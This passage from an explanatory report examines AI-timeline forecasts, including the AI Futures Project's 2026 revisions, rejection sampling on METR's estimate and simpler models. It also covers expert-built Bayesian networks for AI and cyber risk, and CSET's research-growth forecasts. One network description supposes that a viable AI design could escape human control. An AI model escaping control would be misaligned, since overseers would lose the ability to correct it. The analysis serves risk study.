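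The December 2025 model corrected further mistakes in the old one. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. A bug also made the speed-up from early AI assistance too large. With median parameters and an accelerating trend, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller effect of AI on research, and about a year each to new estimates for the horizon trend, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the need for experiment compute.

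The shape of the curve remained in dispute after these corrections. When Kokotajlo replaced the new model's accelerating trend with an exponential one and left his other parameters unchanged, the forecast arrival of the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

### Revisions in April and August 2026

The forecasts soon moved earlier again.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median | Main change |
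|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates from coding speed and revenue added |

The April revision followed METR's release of version 1.1 and its results for three new systems, including Claude Opus 4.6. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If the automated coder is 12 doublings away, Kokotajlo's change brings it forward by a year and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. Unlike the new doubling time, which responds to a measurement, the lower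 required horizon is a judgement about what the measurement means, and no horizon data could have shown it to be right or wrong.

The AI Futures Project had another reason to move its dates forward. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in 2028, and at 75% in mid-2027. This method needs no model of research, but it assumes that the later parts of the scenario will be delayed by the same proportion as the early ones.

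For the August revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, looked for a replacement for the time horizon. They had come to see its weaknesses as "huge", since nobody knew which horizon an automated coder needed or how sharply the trend would bend. Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so their simple version of the method has uplift minus 1 growing exponentially:

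months remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would give, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. With these values, the formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

This method's weakest input is its estimate of the present uplift. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave 1.25 for a model from September 2025 and 4 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both figures summarize opinions, the first as a median among heavy users and the second as a geometric mean. A METR study of software developers found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls that study's method unreliable and the true effect probably larger, because some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a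 present uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

The forecasters used uplift, time horizons and company revenue as three separate ways to set the full model's requirement for an automated coder. All three gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. However, they chose many of the parameters by judgement, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that a subconscious wish to confirm earlier views may have influenced these choices. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

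Two less visible changes also affected the results. The old code treated the current pace of progress as what people would achieve without AI. Once AI makes a noticeable contribution, this assumption counts AI's help twice and makes the forecast too early. The new version also requires a new model to be trained before better software brings any benefit, which makes very fast progress after the automated coder less likely.

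In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All the forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make them impossible to score.

### Filtering the runs to match new evidence

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic provided an unexpected test of these forecasts. A 1.9-fold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI, implies an AI-driven speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of less than 4%. If the 1.7 is right, the log score of his forecast is above 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip (lower is better). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also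 calculate that such a speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most other measures had lagged behind the scenario.

A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress is a much larger change than a 1.7-fold gain in programmers' productivity. With the equal weights in the example above, raising experiment throughput 1.7-fold through coding labour alone would take about nine times as many coders.

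Lifland and colleagues kept the model and all its parameter distributions, but discarded the runs that did not match the new estimate. This method, called rejection sampling, applies Bayes' rule by counting runs. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 runs produce a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, which gives a prior of 10%. If the filter keeps 400 runs that have a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026, and 340 of them are among the 1,000 early runs, the posterior is 340 out of 400, or 85%. The discarded runs had combinations of parameters that implied too little help from AI.

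In the real model, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027 among the surviving runs. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

The modellers then added a second condition, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the forecast later, even though it is evidence that AI was already helping in May. Many runs that reach 1.7 in November rise very steeply from a lower level in spring, and the second condition removes the steepest runs, which have the earliest dates. If the speed-up was 1.1 in May, AI's contribution grew from 0.1 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 2.1 months. If it was 1.2, the contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months.

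Each condition also leaves fewer runs to count. With 400 runs, an estimate of 85% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If only one in ten of those runs passed a second filter, the standard error would be 5.6 points. More simulations would reduce the standard error, but the model would still rely on a small part of its parameter space that its authors had thought unlikely.

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler extrapolations:

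| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on November | February 2027 | The model's structure is right |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent rate without further acceleration |
| Research speed-up per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 | The gain from each point keeps growing at its recent rate |
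| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The company's published trend continues |
| Productivity gains reported by staff | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and growth is exponential |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more computing power |

Of the July and September dates for research taste, one uses fixed parameters and the other uses a full distribution. The filtered model gives an earlier date than both because its surviving runs usually start with better research taste and include further gains from automation. After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

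The methods share much of their evidence. Several use data from Anthropic, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasters' overall views. Other people's forecasts add less confirmation than their number suggests, because many of those people were reacting to the same document, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Cotra (2026) reached a still more extreme result from that document in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

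### When to replace a model instead of updating it

An event that a model gave a 4% chance should reduce confidence in the model if other explanations made the event more likely, although a single surprise does not prove the model wrong. Suppose the forecasters had been 90% sure of the model's structure, which gave a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up, and that the alternatives together gave a 30% chance. After the speed-up, the structure has a weight of 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and the alternatives have a weight of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so confidence in the structure should fall from 90% to 55%. Filtering the runs cannot lower this confidence, because every surviving run has the same structure.

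The filter also treats METR's estimate as more exact than it is. METR said that an overall acceleration of 1.3 would not have surprised it. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, which is METR's guess, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.24. A modeller can allow for this uncertainty by weighting each run by how likely METR would have been to arrive at its estimate if that run were true. Suppose 9,600 runs have a small speed-up, 400 have a speed-up of about 1.7, and the estimate was ten times as likely under the second group. If each small speed-up has a weight of 0.1 and each large one a weight of 1, the totals are 960 and 400, so the large speed-ups make up 29% of the posterior, compared with 100% under the strict filter. How far the forecast should move therefore depends heavily on the error in METR's estimate.

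The surviving runs can also be checked against data that the filter did not use. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste in September 2026 matched that of a median human researcher. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project had cited in August, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. This fits the surviving runs, although performance on checkable tasks may overstate AI's judgement in open-ended research.

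The case for a new model is stronger if the surprise has a cause that the old model omits. nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, a late start on large-scale reasoning training, would be such a cause. The filter would treat the resulting jump as an effect of AI assistance and project it forward as a feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the parameter values and the model's structure, but they published quickly and reached no strong conclusion about why their model had been wrong. Until they know why, the wider range of their overall forecast is a better guide than the February 2027 date, which is what the old model implies if METR's estimate is exact.

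Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He considers the first link much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in ability brought a large gain in labour. His view of the second link has changed little. Progress roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of experiment compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but a shortage could still come later. He also sees some evidence that the third link is stronger, since part of the recent speed-up came from research effort yielding more than before.

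On this reading, METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The two outcomes are less distinct in the filtered model, because its parameters are correlated in a way that early automation tends to come with fast progress afterwards.

### A simpler model as a check

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to tell which assumptions produce a forecast. In February 2026, a METR researcher published a version with eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. This version makes deliberately conservative assumptions. It does not rely on full automation of coding or on superhuman research taste, which drive the larger model's fastest forecasts.

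With compute growth and algorithmic progress at the rates of the time, the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development was late 2032. In most runs, AI efficiency rose 1,000-fold to 10-million-fold by 2035, and research output rose 300-fold to 3,000-fold. Very large gains therefore do not depend on the most speculative parts of the larger model. The date is a less direct check on that model, because 99% automation is a different milestone from a superhuman AI researcher.

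The simplified model also shares the larger one's basic approach, so a mistake in how they model the feedback from AI to research could affect both. It predates METR's report on Anthropic by nine months. Its median of 2032 and the filtered model's median of February 2027 therefore rest on different evidence and assumptions. Only rerunning the simplified model with the November data would show how much of the gap comes from each.

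## Bayesian networks built from expert judgement

A Bayesian network can help answer questions that depend on several separate events, such as whether the supply of chips keeps growing or whether governments restrict AI. Such questions are a poor fit for timeline simulations, which calculate AI progress from growth equations. To build the network, experts decide which events affect which others and estimate how strongly. A computer then calculates the probabilities that follow from their judgements.

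### Nodes, arrows and probability tables

Each variable in the network is a node. An arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second, and the arrows cannot form a loop. Every node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' states, or only a prior if it has no parents.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether an AI milestone is less than three years away. The network has an arrow from compute growth to the milestone and another from the milestone to a benchmark signal, such as an unusually high score.

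| Node | State of its parent | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | No parent | 0.7 |
| Milestone is near | Growth continues | 0.5 |
| Milestone is near | Growth stops | 0.2 |
| Benchmark signal appears | Milestone is near | 0.8 |
| Benchmark signal appears | Milestone is not near | 0.3 |

Before any signal, the probability that the milestone is near is:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41

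If the signal appears, Bayes' rule raises it:

(0.41 × 0.8) / (0.41 × 0.8 + 0.59 × 0.3) = 0.328 / 0.505 ≈ 0.65

The signal also raises the probability of continued compute growth from 0.7 to 0.76, because the milestone is more likely to be near if growth continues. The forecaster can fix a node to see what would follow. For example, if the compute growth node is fixed at "stops", the probability of the milestone is 0.2 before the signal and 0.4 after it.

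The network has no arrow from compute growth to the signal because it assumes conditional independence. Once the forecaster knows whether the milestone is near, news about compute growth does not change the probability of the signal. This assumption could be wrong, since a company with more computing power might use more of it on the benchmark and get a high score with the milestone no nearer. The forecaster would then need to add the arrow, and the signal's table would have four rows instead of two.

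Leaving out arrows keeps large networks manageable. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible combinations of states, but if no node has more than two parents, the network needs at most 80 probabilities to determine how likely each combination is.

### Filling in the tables

A node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k rows in its conditional probability table, so ten parents need 1,024. An expert who spent a minute on each row would need about 17 hours for that node, and many rows would describe combinations that nobody has thought about.

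Some rows of a node's probability table follow from logic. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay written for a prize from the philanthropic Future Fund, describes a network for the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The catastrophe node has five parents and therefore 32 rows, but only two need an estimate. The probability in the other 30 is zero because the catastrophe cannot happen if, for example, nobody builds the AI.

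Another remedy is a noisy-OR table, which treats each parent as a separate cause that may or may not produce the effect. The expert gives one probability for each cause and one, p₀, for the effect occurring without any of them:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The product includes only the causes that are present. For ten parents, the expert gives 11 numbers instead of 1,024. Suppose better algorithms alone would produce a milestone with probability 0.4, more computing power with probability 0.3, and everything else with probability 0.05. With both causes present, the probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.60. The formula assumes that each cause succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the new algorithm works only with the extra computing power, the formula gives wrong answers, and the expert has to fill in a full table for those two parents.

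### Chains of conditional probabilities

An even simpler model, the chain, lists steps that must all succeed, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies the probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used ten such factors to estimate a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They argue that people underestimate how many things have to go right, since AI could fail to meet this definition by being superhuman but too expensive, or cheap but much better at some tasks than others.

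Ten factors that multiply to 0.4% have a geometric mean of 58%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think reaching 10% would take unreasonably high probabilities. It would take a geometric mean of 79%. That difference of 21 points per step is small for estimates of this kind, but it changes the result 25-fold.

One objection is that the chain may leave out other routes to the same outcome. If a step has a 40% chance of success and an independent workaround has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. If three steps like this each had such a workaround, the final probability would roughly triple.

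The steps may also share causes. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, with equal probability, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Taken alone, each step has a 60% chance, and ten factors of 60% multiply to 0.6%. But the true probability that all ten succeed is 17%, because in the fast case they all succeed 35% of the time. Correct conditional estimates would also multiply to 17%, starting at 60% and rising to 75%, 84% and 88% over the next three steps, because each success is evidence that progress is fast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did condition each step on the earlier ones, so this objection applies to them only if their estimates rose too little from step to step. However, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook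 dependencies between events.

People may also anchor on a moderate probability for each factor and adjust it too little. If ten steps each have a 98% chance of success, all ten succeed 82% of the time. An estimator who is reluctant to go above 90% and gives each step that probability gets 35%, and could get a lower figure by splitting the same process into twenty steps.

Splitting an estimate into steps can also reveal mistakes. In an example from *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, general AI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of being built if it is, which gives 24%. The essay then adds a 60% chance that people have an incentive to build it. If AI is feasible, the chance of building it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without, so the total falls to 17%. The essay treats the 24% as an overestimate. However, the new inputs imply a 56% chance of building feasible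 AI, which contradicts the original 80%, and the extra step doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong.

The ten-factor forecast of 0.4% will not resolve until 2043, but it is already hard to reconcile with recent forecasts. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave at least a 35% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If both forecasts are right, such AI would have only about a 1% chance of mastering the remaining tasks at the cost of human labour in the following 15 years.

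### A network that gives dates

The network in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* has 11 yes-or-no nodes. One is whether anyone builds general AI, which has a 5.6% chance by 2043, 31.6% by 2070 and 58.1% by 2100. Building the AI requires affordable hardware and a viable design, each of which has a 65% chance by 2070. If both exist, the chance that someone builds it is 95% with an incentive and 50% without one. A viable design also makes it possible for the AI to escape human control, and people who recognise that danger have less incentive to build it. A viable design can therefore make building the AI both possible and less attractive, which a simple chain cannot represent.

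The essay represents each uncertain input as a distribution and runs the network 10,000 times for every year, as in a timeline simulation. Most of the spread in the results comes from wide distributions around the 65% figures.

The network's weak point is that hardware and design have no parents in common, so it treats them as independent and gives a 42% chance that both exist by 2070. If the same investment drove both, so that they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 65% and the forecast for 2070 would rise from about 32% to about 50%. The dates are also largely inputs. The 65% figures come from earlier analyses, with a straight line drawn from the present to each of them, so the network calculates the consequences of other people's timelines and adds no new evidence about when AI will arrive.

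This network is unusual because it gives dates. Researchers have mostly used Bayesian networks to estimate the risk of harm from AI, and seldom to forecast when AI will gain a capability. The essay cites the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project as an earlier attempt to map how the arguments about AI interact, but that project was also about catastrophic risk. Date forecasts are probably rare partly because a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot represent the feedback from AI to AI research that drives the timeline models. A modeller can copy every node for every year and draw arrows from each year to the next, but the number of tables grows with every year added.

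### The 2025 models of cyber risk

The largest recent application is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), which uses nine networks to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with AI of a given ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which is also intended for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The method relies on experts because there is little data on harm that AI has caused.

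Each scenario combines a type of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, with a type of target and a broad method. The team kept combinations that were realistic, had often occurred and differed from each other. They also excluded any in which they didn't expect AI to help attackers noticeably, so a finding that AI increases risk in most of the nine scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

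All nine networks calculate expected annual damage as a product:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $200,000 of damage, the total damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the total roughly doubles.

A separate part of the network estimates the probability that an attack succeeds. The team divided each attack into general stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that every stage must succeed. The stages therefore form a chain, in which each stage's probability of success depends on the previous stage and on the AI's ability. Where any one of several methods is enough for a stage, the network combines their probabilities as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), which is the noisy-OR formula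 for two causes with p₀ set to zero.

These simplifications limit the networks. They can calculate the overall chance of a successful attack, but not the chance that one stage succeeds given that another did, because nobody estimated those conditional probabilities. They mostly calculate forward, from AI ability to damage, and make little use of the backward reasoning that raised the milestone's probability from 0.41 to 0.65.

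### From benchmark results to probabilities

The networks measure AI ability by the hardest task the AI can solve on a benchmark. The team considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. They chose Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles that can be ranked by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They linked each factor in a network to one of these benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimates for that part of an attack are extrapolated from technical puzzles.

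For the best AI of autumn 2025, the team used scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. By the end of that year, the best Cybench score was 82%. Users can account for this by simply entering the higher score, but the networks have no estimates for AI that can do more than the hardest task requires.

Experts must use judgement to get from a benchmark task to a probability, and a pilot study from March 2025 shows how much their estimates can differ. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about a single stage, creating working malicious software. They told the experts that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of success, then showed them five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI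 could solve. The average estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve nearly everything in the benchmark.

Seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining five had worked in two groups, which disagreed. For the fourth task, the three experts in one group gave estimates of 55% to 60%, and the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such an AI. The second thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of ability in messy real work. Because each group had discussed the question together, the five answers are closer to two independent opinions. Some experts also felt that seeing increasingly hard tasks had pushed their estimates up, which is another example of anchoring. The researchers concluded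 that more puzzles would not settle the disagreement, and recommended experiments that measure how much AI helps people in practice.

### Experts and language models as estimators

For the December models, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one network, for ransomware attacks on small companies. Even this required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts answered again after a discussion led by skilled forecasters.

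A computer then fits a distribution to every answer and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes the values for all its factors from one expert. If a run mixed experts, it would often pair one expert's high estimate for the number of attackers with another's low estimate for the damage, and the simulation would produce extreme totals less often than the experts expect.

Experts who disagree with their colleagues should normally be less sure of themselves. The team measured this as the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their estimates from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some of the nine experts were probably overconfident. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline they had been given, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Both answers look like lapses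 of attention.

Nine networks need thousands of estimates, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware network, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The network multiplies these quantities, so the gaps compound. For example, halving three of them cuts the total to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times Claude's.

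For AI at the level of autumn 2025, seven of the nine networks gave a higher risk than without AI, and two gave a lower one: espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Some of the model's written reasons mention that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The other cause is an artefact of how it expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the networks use a distribution with a mean of

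(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A baseline with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 9 has a mean of 3. If the language model keeps the minimum and most likely value but lowers the maximum to 3, the mean drops to 2, and the network shows an unintended one-third reduction in risk. Murray and colleagues describe all the results of the December models as illustrative and warn against reading them as a forecast.

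### Evidence on accuracy

Nobody has yet scored an expert-built network for AI against outcomes. Two studies from 2026 test related methods on other subjects.

In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) used 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people had made on 303 yes-or-no questions in a US government tournament. The networks learned their probability tables from the data and predicted each outcome from features of an individual forecast, including its distance from the crowd's consensus. Martin compared the networks with logistic regression and with the consensus. The consensus was an average that gave more weight to people who had been accurate and had updated their forecasts often, and it was then moved away from 50%.

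| Method | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Recalibrated consensus | 0.985 |
| Best Bayesian networks | about 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | about 0.83 |

The networks did not improve on the consensus, although they had information about it. One likely reason is that they sort every number into a few categories. Cutting the forecasts from 120 levels to ten lost about 40% of the information they shared with the other variables. Adding a person's track record and the time left until the deadline didn't help, and neither did letting the networks learn how the predictors depend on each other. The study did not test calibration. Its networks also had abundant data, whereas the AI networks have almost none and depend on the quality of the structure and numbers that experts supply. Still, the study suggests that a well-made average of many forecasts is hard to beat, and anyone who builds a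 network for AI progress should compare it with such an average.

The other study concerns the updating itself. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), a language model searches the web and revises its forecast after each search. Normally it just states a new probability. Murphy compared this informal updating with an explicit version based on Bayes' rule, for which a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no":

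new log odds = old log odds + α × ln((r_yes + 0.5) / (r_no + 0.5))

If α is 1, ratings of 8 and 4 multiply the odds by 1.9, which moves a forecast from 50% to 65%. A smaller α gives the evidence less weight, to allow for search results that repeat each other. If α is 0.35, the same ratings move the forecast only to 56%.

| Method, on 80 backtest questions | Brier Index (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score |
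|---|---|---|
| Informal updating | 70.4 | 0.088 |
| Best explicit updating | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Starting forecast, no search results | 63.1 | 0.136 |

The explicit method improved the forecasts only about a third as much as informal updating did, even though Murphy gave it an advantage by choosing the best α using the same 80 questions. In one version the best α was zero, so the most accurate forecasts made no use of the evidence.

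The output of Bayes' rule can only be as good as the likelihoods that go in, so the rule itself is not at fault here. A rating out of ten is a crude substitute for the probability of seeing a particular page of text, and people filling in a table for a benchmark signal face a similar difficulty. Murphy's result is a reason to doubt that writing out the formula makes a forecast more accurate. A stronger reason to write it out is transparency, because readers can see which number they disagree with.

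### Limits of the networks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and subsequent analysis to identify obstacles to better models. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one stage of an attack tends to be good at the others. Estimating the dependencies is laborious, because the number of pairs that could be correlated rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. In the cyber-risk networks, stages that depend on the same benchmark share its score, which captures some of this correlation but leaves out anything the two benchmarks do not measure.

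The networks also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. They cover only the scenarios someone thought to include, so their totals are often lower bounds. A company can use a lower bound to help compare two safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe.

Validation is the hardest problem. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Using language models to simulate experts adds another difficulty, because they belong to the class of systems whose risks they are estimating.

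Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result moves when one input changes. In the three-node example, raising the probability of continued compute growth from 0.7 to 0.8 moves the result from 0.65 to 0.68, while raising the chance of a false signal from 0.3 to 0.5 moves it from 0.65 to 0.53. The forecaster would therefore gain more from studying how often that benchmark has misled people than from refining the estimate of compute growth. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different structures. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but rank the same safeguards in the same order, which is enough for some decisions. A ranking isn't enough for forecasting when AI will reach a milestone, because the forecaster needs the number itself.

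## Predicting which research areas will grow

Forecasts of research growth are much easier to score than those from expert-built networks, because databases of scientific papers show which subjects grew in any past year. One well-documented system is the Map of Science, an online tool from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It divides the world's research into tens of thousands of small areas and flags those likely to grow unusually fast over the next three years.

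### FUSE and the problem of defining success

The method grew out of Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2017. The programme's starting hypothesis, set out in IARPA's *FUSE*, was that emerging technologies leave traces in papers and patents. At the time, analysts needed months to assess a single technical area. *FUSE* (Murdick, 2010), a briefing for potential contractors, proposed software that would assess every area within 24 hours and rank the ones most worth an analyst's attention.

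IARPA planned to test the software against case studies of past technologies, such as DNA microarrays, and to have experts judge the top entries in each ranking. The eventual target was for experts to consider more than 80% of these entries worth reviewing. This target measured expert interest more than forecasting accuracy, because an area can be worth reviewing and still never grow.

Murdick, the first manager of FUSE, later co-wrote the study behind the Georgetown forecasts. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) report in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* that the main challenge in FUSE was finding a defensible way to define and measure performance. The programme tried comparing its rankings with expert opinion and checking how often later papers used the terms it had picked out. Tiny paper counts produced huge growth rates, results depended on the threshold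 for "emerging", and later information leaked into the training data.

### A benchmark from storm forecasting

After consulting potential users, the programme settled on a comparison with weather forecasts. Warnings of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and forecasters miss about half of the storms that occur. If there are 100 storms, they correctly predict 50, miss 50 and give 100 false alarms. The Critical Success Index (CSI) combines these numbers:

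CSI = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct warnings (true positives), FP the number of false alarms (false positives) and FN the number of missed storms (false negatives). Here the CSI is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. Klavans and colleagues adopted 25% as the benchmark for predicting research growth three years ahead.

The index ignores calm days that forecasters correctly called calm. Someone who never predicts a storm is right on most days but has a CSI of zero. The index also follows directly from precision (the share of warnings that prove correct) and recall (the share of storms that forecasters predict):

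1/CSI = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

The CSI can therefore never be higher than the precision. The storm comparison suggests that people will act on warnings of this quality, but it does not show how hard research growth is to predict. The CSI of a simple rule is a better measure of that difficulty.

### Sorting papers into clusters

Klavans and colleagues wanted to forecast every area of science at once instead of a few dozen chosen ones. They followed the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists form communities around shared problems and that citations can reveal these communities. Their newer set of clusters contains 43 million papers joined by about a billion citation links. An algorithm sorted the papers into 104,677 clusters whose members cite each other much more often than they would if the links were random. Each later paper joins the cluster that its references link to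 most.

Clustering papers by citations alone sometimes groups papers on very different subjects because one happened to cite the other. In *Big changes to the Map of Science*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET team that runs the map, explains that it therefore switched to a method that also uses text. A language model turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The clustering algorithm then works on a network that combines text similarity with citations.

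The algorithm involves chance, so different runs can put the same paper in different clusters. To address this, according to its *Documentation* for the cluster data, ETO runs the algorithm five times, discards any link whose two papers end up together in fewer than three runs, and clusters the remaining network again. It then dissolves clusters of fewer than 50 papers and moves their members to the clusters with the strongest links to them. Since December 2025 the map has had nearly 92,000 clusters.

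### What counts as exceptional growth

The forecasts concern a cluster's share of all the papers published in a year, so general growth in publishing does not count. Annual growth is measured from the cluster's peak:

g = (S_target / S_peak)^(1/(target year − peak year)) − 1

S is the cluster's share, the target year is three years after the forecast year, and the peak year is the year with the highest share up to the forecast year. Growth is exceptional if g is more than 8%. Business analysts traditionally use 10% revenue growth to pick out promising markets. Because the total number of papers grows by about 2% a year, 8% growth in share is roughly 10% growth in papers.

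To qualify, a cluster that is at its peak share in the forecast year must have a 26% higher share three years later. One that peaked two years before the forecast must exceed that peak by 47% by the same date. Both thresholds equal growth of about 8% a year from the peak. In an example from Klavans and colleagues, a cluster's share grew by 14.8% a year after the forecast but by only 6.3% a year from its earlier peak, so it does not qualify.

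This definition is much stricter than ordinary growth. CSET counted 50,076 clusters that had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, while its model forecast exceptional growth for only 4,187. An unflagged cluster that grows by 10% a year therefore does not prove the forecast wrong.

### Four indicators and a ranking

To find the clusters most likely to qualify, Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators in a probit regression, which adds up weighted indicators and converts the total into a probability using the normal distribution. They kept four:

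| Indicator | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recency of papers | 0.473 | Average of 1/(age + 1) for papers from the last ten years |
| Stage | 0.292 | 1/(years since the peak + 1) |
| Papers in top journals | 0.113 | Number of papers in 250 leading journals |
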